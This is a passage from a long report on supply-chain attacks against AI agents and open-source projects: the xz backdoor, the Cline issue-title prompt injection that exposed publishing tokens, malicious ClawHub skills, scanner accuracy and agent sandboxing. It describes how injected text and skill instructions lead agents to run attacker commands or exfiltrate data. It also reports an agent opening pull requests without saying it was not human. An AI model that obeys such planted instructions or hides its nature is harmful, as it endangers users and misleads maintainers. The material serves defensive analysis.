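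Users normally report problems to the maintainers, but in this case one of the maintainers was the attacker. When the memory errors appeared, Jia Tan published a false fix, then replaced the test files with ones containing a corrected backdoor and gave a plausible explanation for the change. Freund reported the backdoor to Debian and a private mailing list for Linux distributions instead, because someone inside the project seemed to be involved.

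After the attack, the Linux Foundation circulated a list of warning signs for maintainers. They include persistent approaches from little-known people, requests for maintainer status from newcomers, endorsements from other unknown accounts, and pull requests containing files that nobody can read. All of these fit the xz attack, but the first two also fit many honest volunteers. Vincent Koc, now the OpenClaw Foundation's chief architect, told GitHub that he turned to security work on OpenClaw to get the attention of Steinberger, who had been ignoring him.

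### Merge badges at OpenClaw

Jia Tan needed years to build a reputation, but some people at OpenClaw tried to build one by copying others' work. The project gave contributors badges showing how many of their pull requests had been merged, and maintainers treated a high number as a sign of trust. Koc said that people duplicated other contributors' pull requests to collect merges, so the team had to work out which submission was the original.

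This doesn't show that any of them planned an attack. Merged changes to a famous project look good on a job application, and Steinberger described a company that used an automated pull request to promote its product. Apostol's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* reports a commercial motive in a similar case. An AI agent using the name Kai Gritun opened over 100 pull requests to open-source projects in two weeks, and several well-known projects merged its work without being told it wasn't human. The agent then emailed maintainers to offer paid services, citing the merged changes as proof of competence.

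Still, a maintainer who relies on a merge count can't tell a job seeker from an attacker. The count was always a rough measure, but raising it used to take a lot of work. An agent can now do that work for many accounts at once, including accounts that vouch for each other, as Kumar and Ens did for Jia Tan.

Checking who contributors are would help only partly. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) describes a meeting where government participants said it was important to them to identify the people who develop the software they use. But an attacker can take over a real person's account and inherit its history. In May 2026, the Linux distribution Fedora began investigating a contributor's account that had been making erratic, apparently AI-driven changes to bug reports, according to Linuxiac's *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns*. The contributor said somebody had stolen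 the account. Developers of Fedora's installer had already accepted patches linked to it and then reverted them. The first checks found nothing clearly malicious.

### What transcripts, screenshots and tests can show

OpenClaw's maintainers now ask for agent transcripts, screenshots and test results, which are evidence about the change itself. Steinberger said a transcript lets the team see how the pull request came about. A spring 2026 version of OpenClaw's contributing guide also tells people to get an AI review before submitting and to include before-and-after pictures of any visible change.

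Tests are stronger evidence than screenshots or transcripts because a maintainer can rerun them, though they cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. A screenshot shows at most that a feature worked once on one machine, and it may be fake. If a transcript is genuine and complete, it can show that a contributor never considered how a feature affects the rest of the program.

Agents can also produce this evidence by following instructions. ClawHub's *OpenClaw Contributor* is a skill that tells an agent how to prepare a pull request for the project, with tests, screenshots and a note that AI was involved. It includes a script for drafting the description. The skill may well be meant to save the maintainers trouble, and a contributor who follows it will probably submit better work. But it also makes the evidence as easy to produce as the merges were to obtain.

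Jia Tan would have met most of OpenClaw's requirements. The first change merged under that full name added tests to xz, and the replacement of the infected files came with a plausible explanation. The requirements are good at stopping people who haven't tested or thought about their changes, a problem the maintainers face every day, but they do little against someone who does careful work for two years to prepare an attack.

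### How an AI helper exposed Cline's releases

Cline, an open-source coding agent, had a smaller version of OpenClaw's problem. Strangers kept opening issues (public bug reports and feature requests), and Cline's developers had to sort them. On 21 December 2025, the developers gave this job to a Claude agent, which read each new issue and could run shell commands on the machine that processed it. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue.

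The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw within days. An issue's title went straight into Claude's prompt, so a stranger could write a title that made Claude run the stranger's code. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) and Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) both describe how an attacker could then reach the tokens used to publish Cline. Claude couldn't change Cline's code or publish anything itself, but the job running it shared a cache (files that automated jobs reuse to save time) with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker could plant altered files in the cache for the nightly job to load. That job held the publishing tokens, which also worked for ordinary releases.

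The table also includes *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026), which reconstructs the attack from archived GitHub activity, and *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), which reports on StepSecurity's monitoring of npm.

| Date (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the AI helper | Cline |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately | Khan |
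| 28 January | Someone opens an issue that exploits it | Bargury |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw, and Cline removes the helper within 30 minutes | Cline |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced all its publishing tokens | Khan |
| 17 February, 11:26 | Someone publishes Cline 2.3.0 with a stolen token | Cline |
| 17 February, 11:40 | StepSecurity's system flags the release | Likhith |
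| 17 February, 19:23 | Cline publishes a clean version | Cline |

Khan wrote to Cline at least four more times before going public, and got no substantive answer. The attack had already begun 12 days before Khan went public. Bargury concludes that the attacker had found Khan's experiments in a test repository that Khan had left public.

Cline's developers then made a second mistake when they replaced their tokens, deleting the wrong npm token and leaving the exposed one active. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to hold working credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that none of the old tokens worked, but the release six days later showed that at least one was still active.

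Apart from the version number, version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program differed from the previous release only by an added instruction that made npm also install the newest OpenClaw, without asking the user. People downloaded version 2.3.0 about 4,000 times in eight hours. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads of the program for the preceding month, or around 4,600 in an average eight hours, so most people who installed it during the attack seem to have received version 2.3.0. The number of affected machines is unknown.

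Accounts of the harm differ, but Plate's view that the release was closer to a prank than a serious attack fits the evidence better. Krebs on Security (2026) described thousands of systems with a rogue copy of OpenClaw that had full access to the machine. Likhith called OpenClaw unusually dangerous to install because it runs permanently in the background and can execute any command, but Plate found that the added instruction did not set up or start that background service. Likhith also cited a critical flaw in versions before 2026.1.29, which wouldn't have been in the newest version in mid-February. An attacker could still have used the same token to deliver a password stealer.

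The attacker may also have held the tokens for Cline's editor extension until Cline replaced them on 9 February. Khan put the extension's installations at five million, and many copies update automatically. Cline later checked every release from the period and found no other unauthorized releases.

### From a stranger's sentence to a published release

A successful prompt injection on a laptop harms the laptop's owner, but one inside a project's automation can harm everyone who installs the project's next release. Before Cline added an AI helper to its automation, an outsider who wanted to reach its users would have needed a merged change, a maintainer's account or a conventional flaw in the build system, but afterwards they only needed to open an issue. Cline's developers later wrote that giving a model shell access while it reads untrusted text amounts to giving every GitHub user that access.

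The flaw was in a short public settings file for Cline's automation. As in the LiteLLM attack, nobody altered the project's source code. Khan's discovery supports the many-eyes argument, since he reported the flaw 11 days after it appeared. But nobody at Cline acted on his report for 39 days, and the attacker was also reading public repositories.

Other projects have made similar mistakes. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,392 automated jobs that used AI on GitHub. The researchers' tool flagged 519 as vulnerable. They checked each one by hand and judged 496 exploitable, or 3.7% of all the jobs. In 86.5% of those cases, the attacker's text could come from an issue. By the time they wrote, maintainers had answered 26 of their reports and accepted or fixed 24.

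Unlike in Cline's case, the danger in 419 of these 496 cases came from what a later script did with the model's answer. For example, in OpenAI's repository for its coding agent Codex, a model read new issues and suggested labels, and a script applied whatever labels came back. An attacker gains little from only getting an issue mislabelled, so the total includes many flaws much less serious than Cline's. Still, 307 cases involved running shell commands or other tools.

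### Separating permissions

Cline's developers had tried to limit the AI helper by allowing it to read the code and edit issues but not publish. The shared cache made this restriction ineffective. LiteLLM's use of Trivy in its pipeline had created a similar weakness without any AI.

Keeping the two jobs separate therefore requires securing everything that passes between them, including stored files. Cline removed its AI helpers and stopped using caches in any job that handles publishing credentials. Khan also recommended publishing test versions under a separate package name, with tokens that can't release the main product.

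Wang, Hou and colleagues found that many projects relied on telling the model to ignore hostile instructions. They consider this inadequate because the model that must follow the warning also reads the attack. They recommend running an AI job only for trusted users or after a maintainer approves it, and accepting only answers from a fixed list, such as the project's existing labels. Of the 1,033 reusable AI components they examined, only 21 had a built-in check on who was triggering them.

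Restricting an issue sorter to trusted users would largely defeat its purpose, since the issues that need sorting come from strangers. The fixed list is the better protection here. A manipulated model could still choose the wrong label, but it couldn't do anything else if it also had no shell. The researchers also suggest giving the agent an issue's number and letting it fetch the text itself, which keeps the maintainers' instructions separate from the stranger's text. The agent still reads that text, however, so this helps only if the model is less likely to follow instructions in text it fetches than in text placed in its prompt.

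### Requiring two people

*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes requiring several people to review a module before it is certified, so that no single maintainer can betray its users. At xz, the infected test files would then have needed Collin's approval. He might have refused them, but he couldn't have read them, and projects like his routinely accept such files. On 28 February 2024, a typo in a build check disabled one of xz's security features. The records list Collin as the committer, so he may have reviewed the change and missed the typo.

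Requiring a second approver also works only if the project has one. Collin had no colleague, so such a rule would have made Jia Tan's offer of help even more welcome. In a project with many unfamiliar accounts, one attacker might control both the author's account and the approver's.

Building releases automatically from the repository would have been more effective against this backdoor, because the unpacking script was only in an archive that Jia Tan had assembled by hand. The attacker would then have had to put the script in the repository, where readers could see it. Arch Linux switched to building xz from the repository on the day Freund reported the problem.

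Requiring a second approval for every merge in OpenClaw would add 500 reviews a day, and tired reviewers would probably start approving changes without reading them. Requiring two approvals only for releases and changes to the project's automation would take much less work.

The registry also has to enforce the approval rule. Cline required maintainers to approve its ordinary releases, but the attacker used the stolen token to upload directly to npm. According to Plate, Cline had already adopted trusted publishing, which uses short-lived credentials, but apparently hadn't turned off the older token-based method. npm recommends restricting token publishing once trusted publishing works.

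### Paying maintainers

Both xz and Cline were attacked through help they had accepted with routine work. Collin was too ill and too busy to answer every patch, and Cline wanted to automate the first reply to users. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that volunteers already struggling with security reports are now receiving a wave of AI-written ones. Maintainers under this pressure have good reason to welcome a capable stranger or an automated assistant.

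If Collin had been paid a salary, he might have had time to review patches himself, or to choose a co-maintainer without strangers rushing him. Some funding does reach projects like OpenClaw, which took part in GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund. The fund combines money with security training, and OpenClaw's maintainers said they gained most from the training and from meeting people with the same problems.

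Paying developers doesn't alone ensure that anyone reads security reports. Cline is a company with a security address and a page advertising its compliance with a recognised security standard, but Khan's messages to it also went unanswered. Its developers called their response time unacceptable and promised a formal process with deadlines for handling reports.

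## Skills and plug-ins from open registries

An attacker can reach OpenClaw's users much more easily by publishing an add-on than by getting a change past its maintainers. Owners can install plug-ins from npm, so plug-ins carry the same risks as other npm packages. Skills, which most people get from ClawHub, are less like packages.

### What a skill contains and how an agent uses it

A skill is a folder built around a text file called SKILL.md, which gives the skill's name, a description and instructions for some task. The folder may also contain scripts, reference documents and a list of dependencies. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 48,682 skills from ClawHub in March 2026 for *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*. Only 44.3% contained executable code, and the rest contained only written instructions.

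Suppose an owner finds on ClawHub a skill for summarizing spreadsheets and installs it with one command. When the owner next asks for a summary, the agent loads SKILL.md into the model's prompt. The model follows the instructions and opens the skill's other documents if it needs them. It then writes a command to run a script or another tool, and OpenClaw runs that command like any other.

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows how a skill like this could do harm. The skill's last instruction is to upload the spreadsheet to an outside address, supposedly to validate it. The folder needs no malicious program, because the agent writes the upload command itself. The model is already following the other steps, and the last one looks like another routine step.

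Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found two real skills that worked this way. One offered financial advice, and its instructions made the agent recommend products through the publisher's affiliate links. The other had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet so the publisher could profit from launching a new token. An owner might legitimately ask an agent to recommend a bank or send a payment, so neither action looks like malware.

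### Skills compared with packages

The table compares a typical package with a ClawHub skill as of early February 2026.

| Question | Package from npm or PyPI | Skill from ClawHub |
|---|---|---|
| Who can publish? | Anyone with an account | Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old |
| Who checks it? | Security companies scan many new releases | Nobody before publication |
| What runs? | The package's code, on installation or when a program uses it | The skill's scripts, and any command the agent writes after reading the instructions |
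| With what access? | Usually everything the program's user can open | The same, including the agent's chat accounts and stored keys |

Packages, including the ones inside OpenClaw, seldom run in isolation, although Snyk (2026), a company that sells security scanning, argues that skills are worse than packages partly because packages do.

An agent reads a skill's instructions each time it uses the skill, then decides what to run. An npm package also has written instructions, but npm ignores them, and a programmer decides which of the package's functions to call. Reviewers of skills therefore have to judge how a model will interpret the instructions as well as what the code does.

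Skill authors also take fewer precautions than package developers. Li, Guo and colleagues found that 30.4% of the skills with an npm manifest had a lockfile, compared with over 90% of mainstream npm projects.

### How many malicious skills ClawHub had

Attackers began uploading malicious skills the same week OpenClaw became famous. OpenSourceMalware found 28 uploaded from 27 to 29 January and another 386 from 31 January to 2 February. The security company Koi (2026) audited the whole registry and traced almost all the malicious skills it found to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

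ClawHavoc's skills were disguised as cryptocurrency tools, video summarizers and updates to ClawHub's own software. Their documentation looked professional but listed a password stealer as a "prerequisite" to install first. The stealer was hosted on another website, so the skill's folder could look clean. A few skills outside the campaign worked differently. One did what it promised but had a backdoor about 180 lines into its working code.

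Published counts of malicious skills range from 76 to 1,184. The table also includes counts from ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) and from the antivirus makers Antiy CERT and Bitdefender.

| Date in 2026 | Malicious skills | Out of | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January to 1 February | more than 230 | – | ClawHub and GitHub | ThaiCERT |
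| 1 February | 341 | 2,857 | All skills then on ClawHub | Koi |
| 31 January to 2 February | 386 | – | One group of uploads | OpenSourceMalware |
| 5 February | 76 | 3,984 | Skills that a person had confirmed as malicious | Snyk |
| 5 February | at least 1,184 | – | Every malicious skill that had ever appeared | Antiy CERT |
| Early February | almost 900 | about 4,500 | Results of an automated scan | Bitdefender |
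| 16 February | 824 | over 10,700 | A repeat of Koi's audit | Koi |

Much of the disagreement comes from timing and method. Antiy CERT's total is the highest because it includes skills that ClawHub had already removed. After those removals, 3,498 skills remained on the registry. Koi's count more than doubled in two weeks, but the registry nearly quadrupled, so the malicious share fell from 11.9% to 7.7%. Snyk's headline also mentions 1,467 "malicious payloads", but that number covers skills with any security flaw, including non-malicious ones with a password left in the text.

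Many of these skills were copies, so there were far fewer distinct attacks than listings. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that all 1,184 came from twelve accounts, and 677 from one of them. Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from a research collection of 703 malicious skills from public registries. This left 193, of which they judged 148 to be clearly malicious. None of these counts measures how many people lost passwords.

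ClawHub may also have had an unusually high share of malicious skills. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) gathered 98,380 skills from two other registries in January, mostly before ClawHavoc. The researchers confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630, and Yang and colleagues later accepted only 95 of them. Those two registries automatically index skills that people have put on GitHub, so an attacker gains less by flooding them with uploads.

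### What the registry changed

ClawHub responded by having VirusTotal (2026), a Google-owned malware-scanning service, check every skill on publication. According to OpenClaw's announcement of the partnership, VirusTotal compares the skill with known malware, and a language model then examines its instructions and scripts. ClawHub automatically approves skills that the model classifies as harmless, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily. OpenClaw admitted in the announcement that this was "not a silver bullet" and that harmful instructions in ordinary language could get through.

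Between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two used the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, another had a file so large that the scanners didn't process it properly, and the other two were financial schemes. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them, and on 1 June it announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills.

Unit 42 didn't publish how many skills it had examined, so its count of five, though small for a registry of that size, is little help in estimating how many others got through.

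### Skills that became harmful later

An attacker can also publish a harmless skill, wait for people to install it and then change it. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign in July 2026 on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel. The attacker published a copy of the public code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a similar name. The copy included Paperclip's own skills, which skills.sh began to list on 5 July.

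The skills were clean for their first six days, so a careful review on 5 July would have found nothing wrong. On 11 July, when the skills were among the most popular on the site, the attacker added a setup document with instructions to download and run a password stealer. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills on 2 August, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs.

News reports of the attack led with 1.7 million downloads, as in TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* on 7 August. The figure is the sum of the install counters for the whole family of skills, and the number of victims is probably much lower, for several reasons:

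- Vercel counts installations, so one person or build server can add to the total many times.
- The skills were in one repository and referred to one another, so someone who installed the set was counted once for each skill. Several counters stood near 300,000, which suggests that many people did this.
- The total includes installations from before 11 July, when the skills were harmless.
- The harmful instructions were in a document that the agent opened only when it had to install or start Paperclip, so many agents may never have read them.

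Attackers can also inflate these numbers, as those behind ClawHavoc did on ClawHub, though Zenity Labs didn't report any inflation in this case. TechRadar noted that users had to remove installed copies themselves.

The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI that month. Researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour, but the skills remained harmful for 22 days. The PyPI packages contained the stealer itself, which scanners are good at recognizing, while the skills contained only directions for fetching it. Yang and colleagues list three outside scanners that skills.sh was using by November but don't say whether it used them in July.

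ClawHub's daily scans are a sensible defense against changed files. They are less useful when a skill fetches instructions or code from a website as it runs, because the publisher can then change what the agent does without changing the skill's files. Snyk found that 2.9% of ClawHub's skills fetch content this way. The financial-advice skill did so by downloading a new list of links before each answer.

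### Honest skills with dangerous flaws

Li, Guo and colleagues looked for mistakes by honest authors, not for malicious skills. They separated the risks that skills share with ordinary packages from those that exist only because an agent uses them. After scanning all 48,682 skills automatically, they checked 3,428 suspicious cases by hand. They also reproduced 40 cases in a sandbox and ran another 200 flagged skills with a live agent.

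The carried-over risks are vulnerable dependencies and flaws in the skill's own code. Of the 3,128 skills whose dependencies the researchers could identify, 49.6% used a dependency version with a known vulnerability. In 78.3% of those skills, at least one vulnerability was already public when the author published the skill. Six months later, 55% of these skills had a new version, but their authors had removed the vulnerable dependency in only 1.7% of cases.

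The 49.6% figure greatly overstates the risk, because an agent's input could reach the faulty function in only 47 of the affected skills (3.0%). Flaws in the skills' own code were more dangerous. The researchers confirmed 315 skills in which text from the agent could run as a command. They exploited 21 of the 22 such flaws they tested in the sandbox, but none of the 14 vulnerable dependencies they tried.

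One risk new to agents is that a skill's written instructions may tell the agent to install software unsafely, for example by running a script straight from the internet. The researchers estimated that 910 skills had such instructions in SKILL.md, while only 40 had them in an installation script. Checking only the scripts would miss most of these skills. Another new risk is that a skill may print a password in its output, which then enters the model's prompt. This was rare, with 22 confirmed cases and perhaps 125 more.

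In the live test, the researchers hid a command in an email or web page that the agent had to process. The agent ran the command in 97 of the 200 cases (48.5%), but the command reached a flaw in the skill in only ten (5.0%). In nearly all the other successful attacks, the agent copied the hostile text into its own command line, and the shell ran it before the skill started. More than half of the skills in the 97 successful attacks had no flaw. When the researchers repeated those attacks with a tool that starts programs without a shell, only ten still worked.

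The 48.5% is not a reliable estimate for current agents, because the test used GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already old, and a stronger model refused the more obvious commands in a pilot test. The finding about the shell is more likely to last, because it depends on how the agent starts programs. It also means that reviewing every skill on ClawHub would not have prevented most of these attacks.

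### How well scanners detect malicious skills

Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Some scanners use a language model, and their results depended on which model they used. The table shows each scanner's best overall result.

| Scanner | Publisher | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own pattern rules | OpenClaw | 7.4% | 0% |
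| skillscan-security | an independent developer | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Tencent | 86.1% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter | an independent developer | 93.0% | 6.3% |
| skillspector | NVIDIA | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| skill-scanner | Cisco | 95.1% | 17.8% |

ClawHub runs the NVIDIA and Tencent scanners in addition to applying its own rules. Scanners that only match patterns did badly on attacks written in plain language. In one set of skills containing such attacks, Cisco's scanner caught 7.5% with its rules alone and 96.8% with a language model added.

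Because most skills are harmless, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct warnings. If 1% of 10,000 skills were malicious, a registry with skill-vetter's error rates would catch 93 of the 100 malicious skills but also block about 624 harmless ones, so only 13% of its warnings would be correct. Many false alarms come from treating any use of passwords or keys as suspicious. For example, one scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending a key back to the service that had issued it.

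Running skill-vetter on the 85,130 skills the researchers collected from ClawHub would cost only about $100, at their estimate of about a tenth of a cent per skill. But if it wrongly flagged 6.3% of them, someone would have to check more than 5,000 false alarms. NVIDIA's scanner issued warnings against installing 45.8% of ClawHub's skills, and users who see warnings on nearly half of all skills will probably learn to ignore them.

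Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, examined the results ClawHub displayed in June from three scanners: one based on a language model, one based on fixed rules, and VirusTotal. Of the 24,148 skills that at least one scanner flagged, all three flagged only 446. Xiong and Zhang then had two people judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The language-model scanner caught 61.1% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention and wrongly flagged 18.7% of the rest. VirusTotal caught 25.1% and wrongly flagged 15.5%, while the fixed-rule scanner caught 21.7% and wrongly flagged 4.6%.

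These detection rates are lower than most of Yang's, partly because the reviewers were looking for any serious concern, which is harder to recognize than malware. The rates may not hold for all of ClawHub because the sample came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly.

### What a formal guarantee covers

Scanners can miss an attack that nobody anticipated. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, proposes SkillFortify, which tries to prove what a skill cannot do. Each skill declares the access it needs to each resource, on a scale of none, read, write and full control. SkillFortify then deliberately overestimates what the skill might do, and the skill passes if even that estimate stays within the declared access.

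For example, a weather skill might declare that it only reads web pages. If SkillFortify passes it, according to the proof, no run of the skill can read the owner's saved passwords. The proof covers only behavior that SkillFortify's model of a skill includes, and it assumes a perfect sandbox and an environment where a skill can't gain rights beyond those it is given. OpenClaw's default settings, which leave the sandbox off, meet neither condition.

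A skill can also do harm while staying within its declared limits. The financial-advice skill needed only to read a web page and answer questions, and its publisher could have declared that honestly. An email skill needs to read and send messages, and a thief could use those same abilities to forward them.

Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills. It raised no false alarms and, judging by its overall score, caught 250 of the malicious ones (92.6%). But tracing how information moves through a skill, one of its more sophisticated methods, found nothing that simple pattern matching had missed. The malicious skills came from known attacks and an existing research collection, so the results are weaker evidence of how well it would detect new kinds of attacks.

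### A small core with many skills

Cohen bases the argument about size on the lines in an agent's own code, but skills also enter the prompt and run commands. If an owner adds 30 skills of 200 lines each to a 3,000-line agent, the skills make up two-thirds of what the owner should read. This example assumes the agent loads skills as OpenClaw does, whereas NanoClaw merges them into the owner's copy of its code.

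A small agent would need about 2,500 skills of 200 lines each to become as long as OpenClaw, so skills alone would rarely make it that long, but their dependencies easily could. Li, Guo and colleagues found one list of 127 Python packages copied into 40 different skills. The packages in Cesarano and Monperrus's AI stack averaged about 27,000 lines, and 19 packages of that size would add half a million lines. A typical skill's packages are probably smaller, and OpenClaw has dependencies of its own, but an agent with a short core can clearly still be a long program.

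Skills also get less attention than a famous agent's core. Everyone who runs the same version of OpenClaw has the same core, so a researcher who finds a flaw in it helps them all. Each owner has a different collection of skills, and few people examine any one of them. Xiong and Zhang found that ClawHub grew from 33,399 skills to 65,175 in 91 days between March and June. The median skill had 515 downloads, but 77.9% of skills had neither a star nor a comment. In a pattern search, 85.1% of the readable skills showed signs of using a sensitive ability, most often running commands or connecting to the internet. These abilities often have legitimate uses, but someone has to check how each skill uses them.

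An owner who installs only a few skills can review them all. At 300 lines an hour, reading ten skills of 200 lines each would take about seven hours. The review would have to include the secondary documents and scripts. The owner would then have to keep those exact copies or read every update, and avoid skills that fetch new instructions as they run.

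## Smaller cores and isolation

Critics of large agents propose two remedies that predate AI agents by decades. Developers can keep the code small enough for an owner to read, and they can confine the agent so that a flaw or a hijacked model does less damage.

### Why less code to trust is better

Every secure system has a trusted computing base, which Heiser defines in *The seL4 Microkernel* (2020) as the part that must work correctly for the system to be secure. On a laptop, this includes the code that checks passwords, because a stranger can log in if that code fails. In a well-designed system, it doesn't include a drawing program, whose failure may lose the owner a drawing but shouldn't compromise security.

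The usual argument for keeping this base small comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), in which Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles. Levchenko was still teaching them to security students in *Principles* (2017), a set of course slides. One principle is to keep the design as simple and small as possible. People don't normally try to open files they shouldn't, so normal use won't expose a mistake that would let them. Somebody therefore has to inspect the protection code line by line, which is practical only if there isn't much of it.

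Under another principle, least privilege, each program should have only the rights it needs for its job. This limits the damage from a mistake and reduces the amount of code reviewers have to read. If only the mail program can open the mailbox, nobody has to check the calendar program for email leaks. Isolation therefore also makes the trusted base smaller without deleting any code.

Saltzer and Schroeder also advised developers to list what a program may do, not what it may not. If a developer forgets to permit something harmless, a user soon complains, but a failure to forbid something dangerous can go unnoticed. OpenClaw's incomplete denylist of protected settings was a mistake of this second kind.

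### What small size made possible in seL4

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that does only the bare minimum and leaves jobs such as file storage and networking to separate programs. Heiser, one of its developers, says it has about 10,000 lines of code, compared with about 20 million for the Linux kernel.

In 2009 seL4's developers completed a computer-checked mathematical proof that the kernel's code does only what its specification allows. The proof rules out many common attacks, such as making the kernel run injected code. Later proofs show that, when correctly configured, seL4 stops programs from reading or changing data without permission.

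Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the seL4 kernel, has published figures on the original work. The first verified version had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 of the C lines and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 for each line it verified. Designing, writing, documenting and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, including the time spent inventing new tools. At the same rate of 300 verified lines per person-year, OpenClaw's half a million lines would take nearly 1,700 person-years. A second team could reuse the tools and would work faster, but it would also have to keep up with the 500 changes OpenClaw merges each day. seL4's developers accept a change to the main code that breaks a proof only if someone repairs the proof too, and the proofs have grown to well over a million lines.

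seL4 is also small because it leaves so much out. Someone still has to write or adapt the device drivers, file systems and network software, and Heiser admits that this is a lot of work. The benefit is that an attacker who takes over the file system gets only the file system. Heiser's group studied known Linux compromises with the highest severity rating and estimated that a microkernel design would have prevented 29% of them and made another 55% less than critical. The group has an obvious interest in that result, and 16% would have stayed critical even so.

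The proof has limits that matter more for an agent than for a kernel. It assumes that the hardware works and that the specification describes what people want, and it doesn't yet cover secrets that leak through timing. Developers can specify exactly when a kernel may let a program read a block of memory, but nobody can specify as exactly how an agent should deal sensibly with an email. A proof could cover an agent's permission checks, but not the judgement of the language model they constrain.

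### How NanoClaw confines its agents

NanoClaw has no proof, but its design follows the principle of least privilege. Cohen assumes that any agent may turn malicious, so he relies on the operating system to restrict it.

According to NanoClaw's website, one program on the owner's computer receives every chat message. It works out which agent each message is for, writes the message to a small database and starts a Docker container for that session. The agent and its shell commands run inside the container without administrator rights. The agent can see only the folders the owner has chosen to share. It writes its reply to a second database, and the program outside the container delivers it.

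In February, NanoClaw created a container for each run and destroyed it afterwards. It now keeps one for each active session. Sessions in the same group of agents share a workspace and memory, but separate groups don't, so an agent in a family chat can't read the work agent's files.

The agent can read NanoClaw's own code in some cases but can't change it. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could edit the program that runs outside the container, and the altered code would run with the owner's full rights after the next restart. The agent also can't access the list of folders that an owner may share. By default, NanoClaw refuses to share files and folders whose names suggest passwords or login keys, but this denylist wouldn't catch a password in a file called notes.txt.

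Some changes a NanoClaw agent makes can outlast its container, although Cohen wrote that "nothing an agent does can persist" once the container is gone. Cohen's claim is true of the application code, but according to NanoClaw's security documentation, the agent can write to its group's folder, and the owner's main agent can also write to a database on the host. A hijacked agent could save a false instruction in its memory, and the next container would load it.

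### OpenClaw's defaults and its sandbox

OpenClaw's container sandbox is still off by default. TechSpot noted that version 2.0 hadn't changed this, and OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* confirmed it in September 2026. Cohen wrote that most users never turn the sandbox on, though he gave no figures.

OpenClaw's *Security* pages describe its defaults as conservative. The defaults restrict who can talk to the agent, and the owner has to list the group chats that may use it. But the defaults don't limit what the agent does after it opens a hostile email. By default, an agent with the messaging tool can also send messages on any of the owner's chat services.

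Owners who turn on OpenClaw's sandbox get strict settings. *Sandboxing*, a manual page from June, describes a container with no network connection and a workspace separate from the agent's normal one. Owners can sandbox every session or exempt their main conversation. Cohen's post claimed that all sandboxed agents shared a container, but by June each agent had its own by default, and sharing was optional.

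| | NanoClaw by default | OpenClaw by default | OpenClaw with its Docker sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where shell commands run | in a container | on the owner's machine | in a container |
| Files that commands can open | folders the owner shares | everything the owner can open | a separate workspace |
| Network access for commands | unrestricted | unrestricted | none |
| Containers | one per active session | none | one per agent |

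OpenClaw's sandbox restricts network access more than NanoClaw does by default. NanoClaw has an option called egress lockdown that forces all of an agent's traffic through one gateway, but the owner has to turn it on.

OpenClaw's sandbox covers less of the program, however. The Gateway, the chat connections, the stored credentials and any tool that the owner exempts all stay outside it. Outside researchers found the most flaws in the Gateway. The maintainers write that the sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary". According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the sandbox in its coding agent, Claude Code, covers shell commands but not the agent's own file tools. An owner therefore can't tell from the word "sandboxed" which parts of an agent run outside the sandbox.

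OpenClaw's maintainers have a practical reason for leaving the sandbox off. They told GitHub that users complained when they tightened the limits on the agent's workspace, and Steinberger said it was hard to balance convenience against a safe default. The manual page shows why people might complain. Anyone who installed OpenClaw from npm has to build the container image first. The default image lacks Node, which many JavaScript tools need, and with no network connection, a script that looks up the weather can't work. The researcher Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that such systems have a basic tension, because the access that makes an agent interesting also makes it dangerous.

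According to TechSpot, even without a container, OpenClaw 2.0 keeps passwords out of the chat history and the model's prompt, limits file access to the workspace, and cancels an approval if an automated task starts behaving differently. OpenClaw's own code enforces these limits, so a flaw in that code can defeat them. The project also assumes that everyone who shares a Gateway trusts one another, and it advises people who don't to run separate Gateways with separate credentials.

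### What else a NanoClaw owner has to trust

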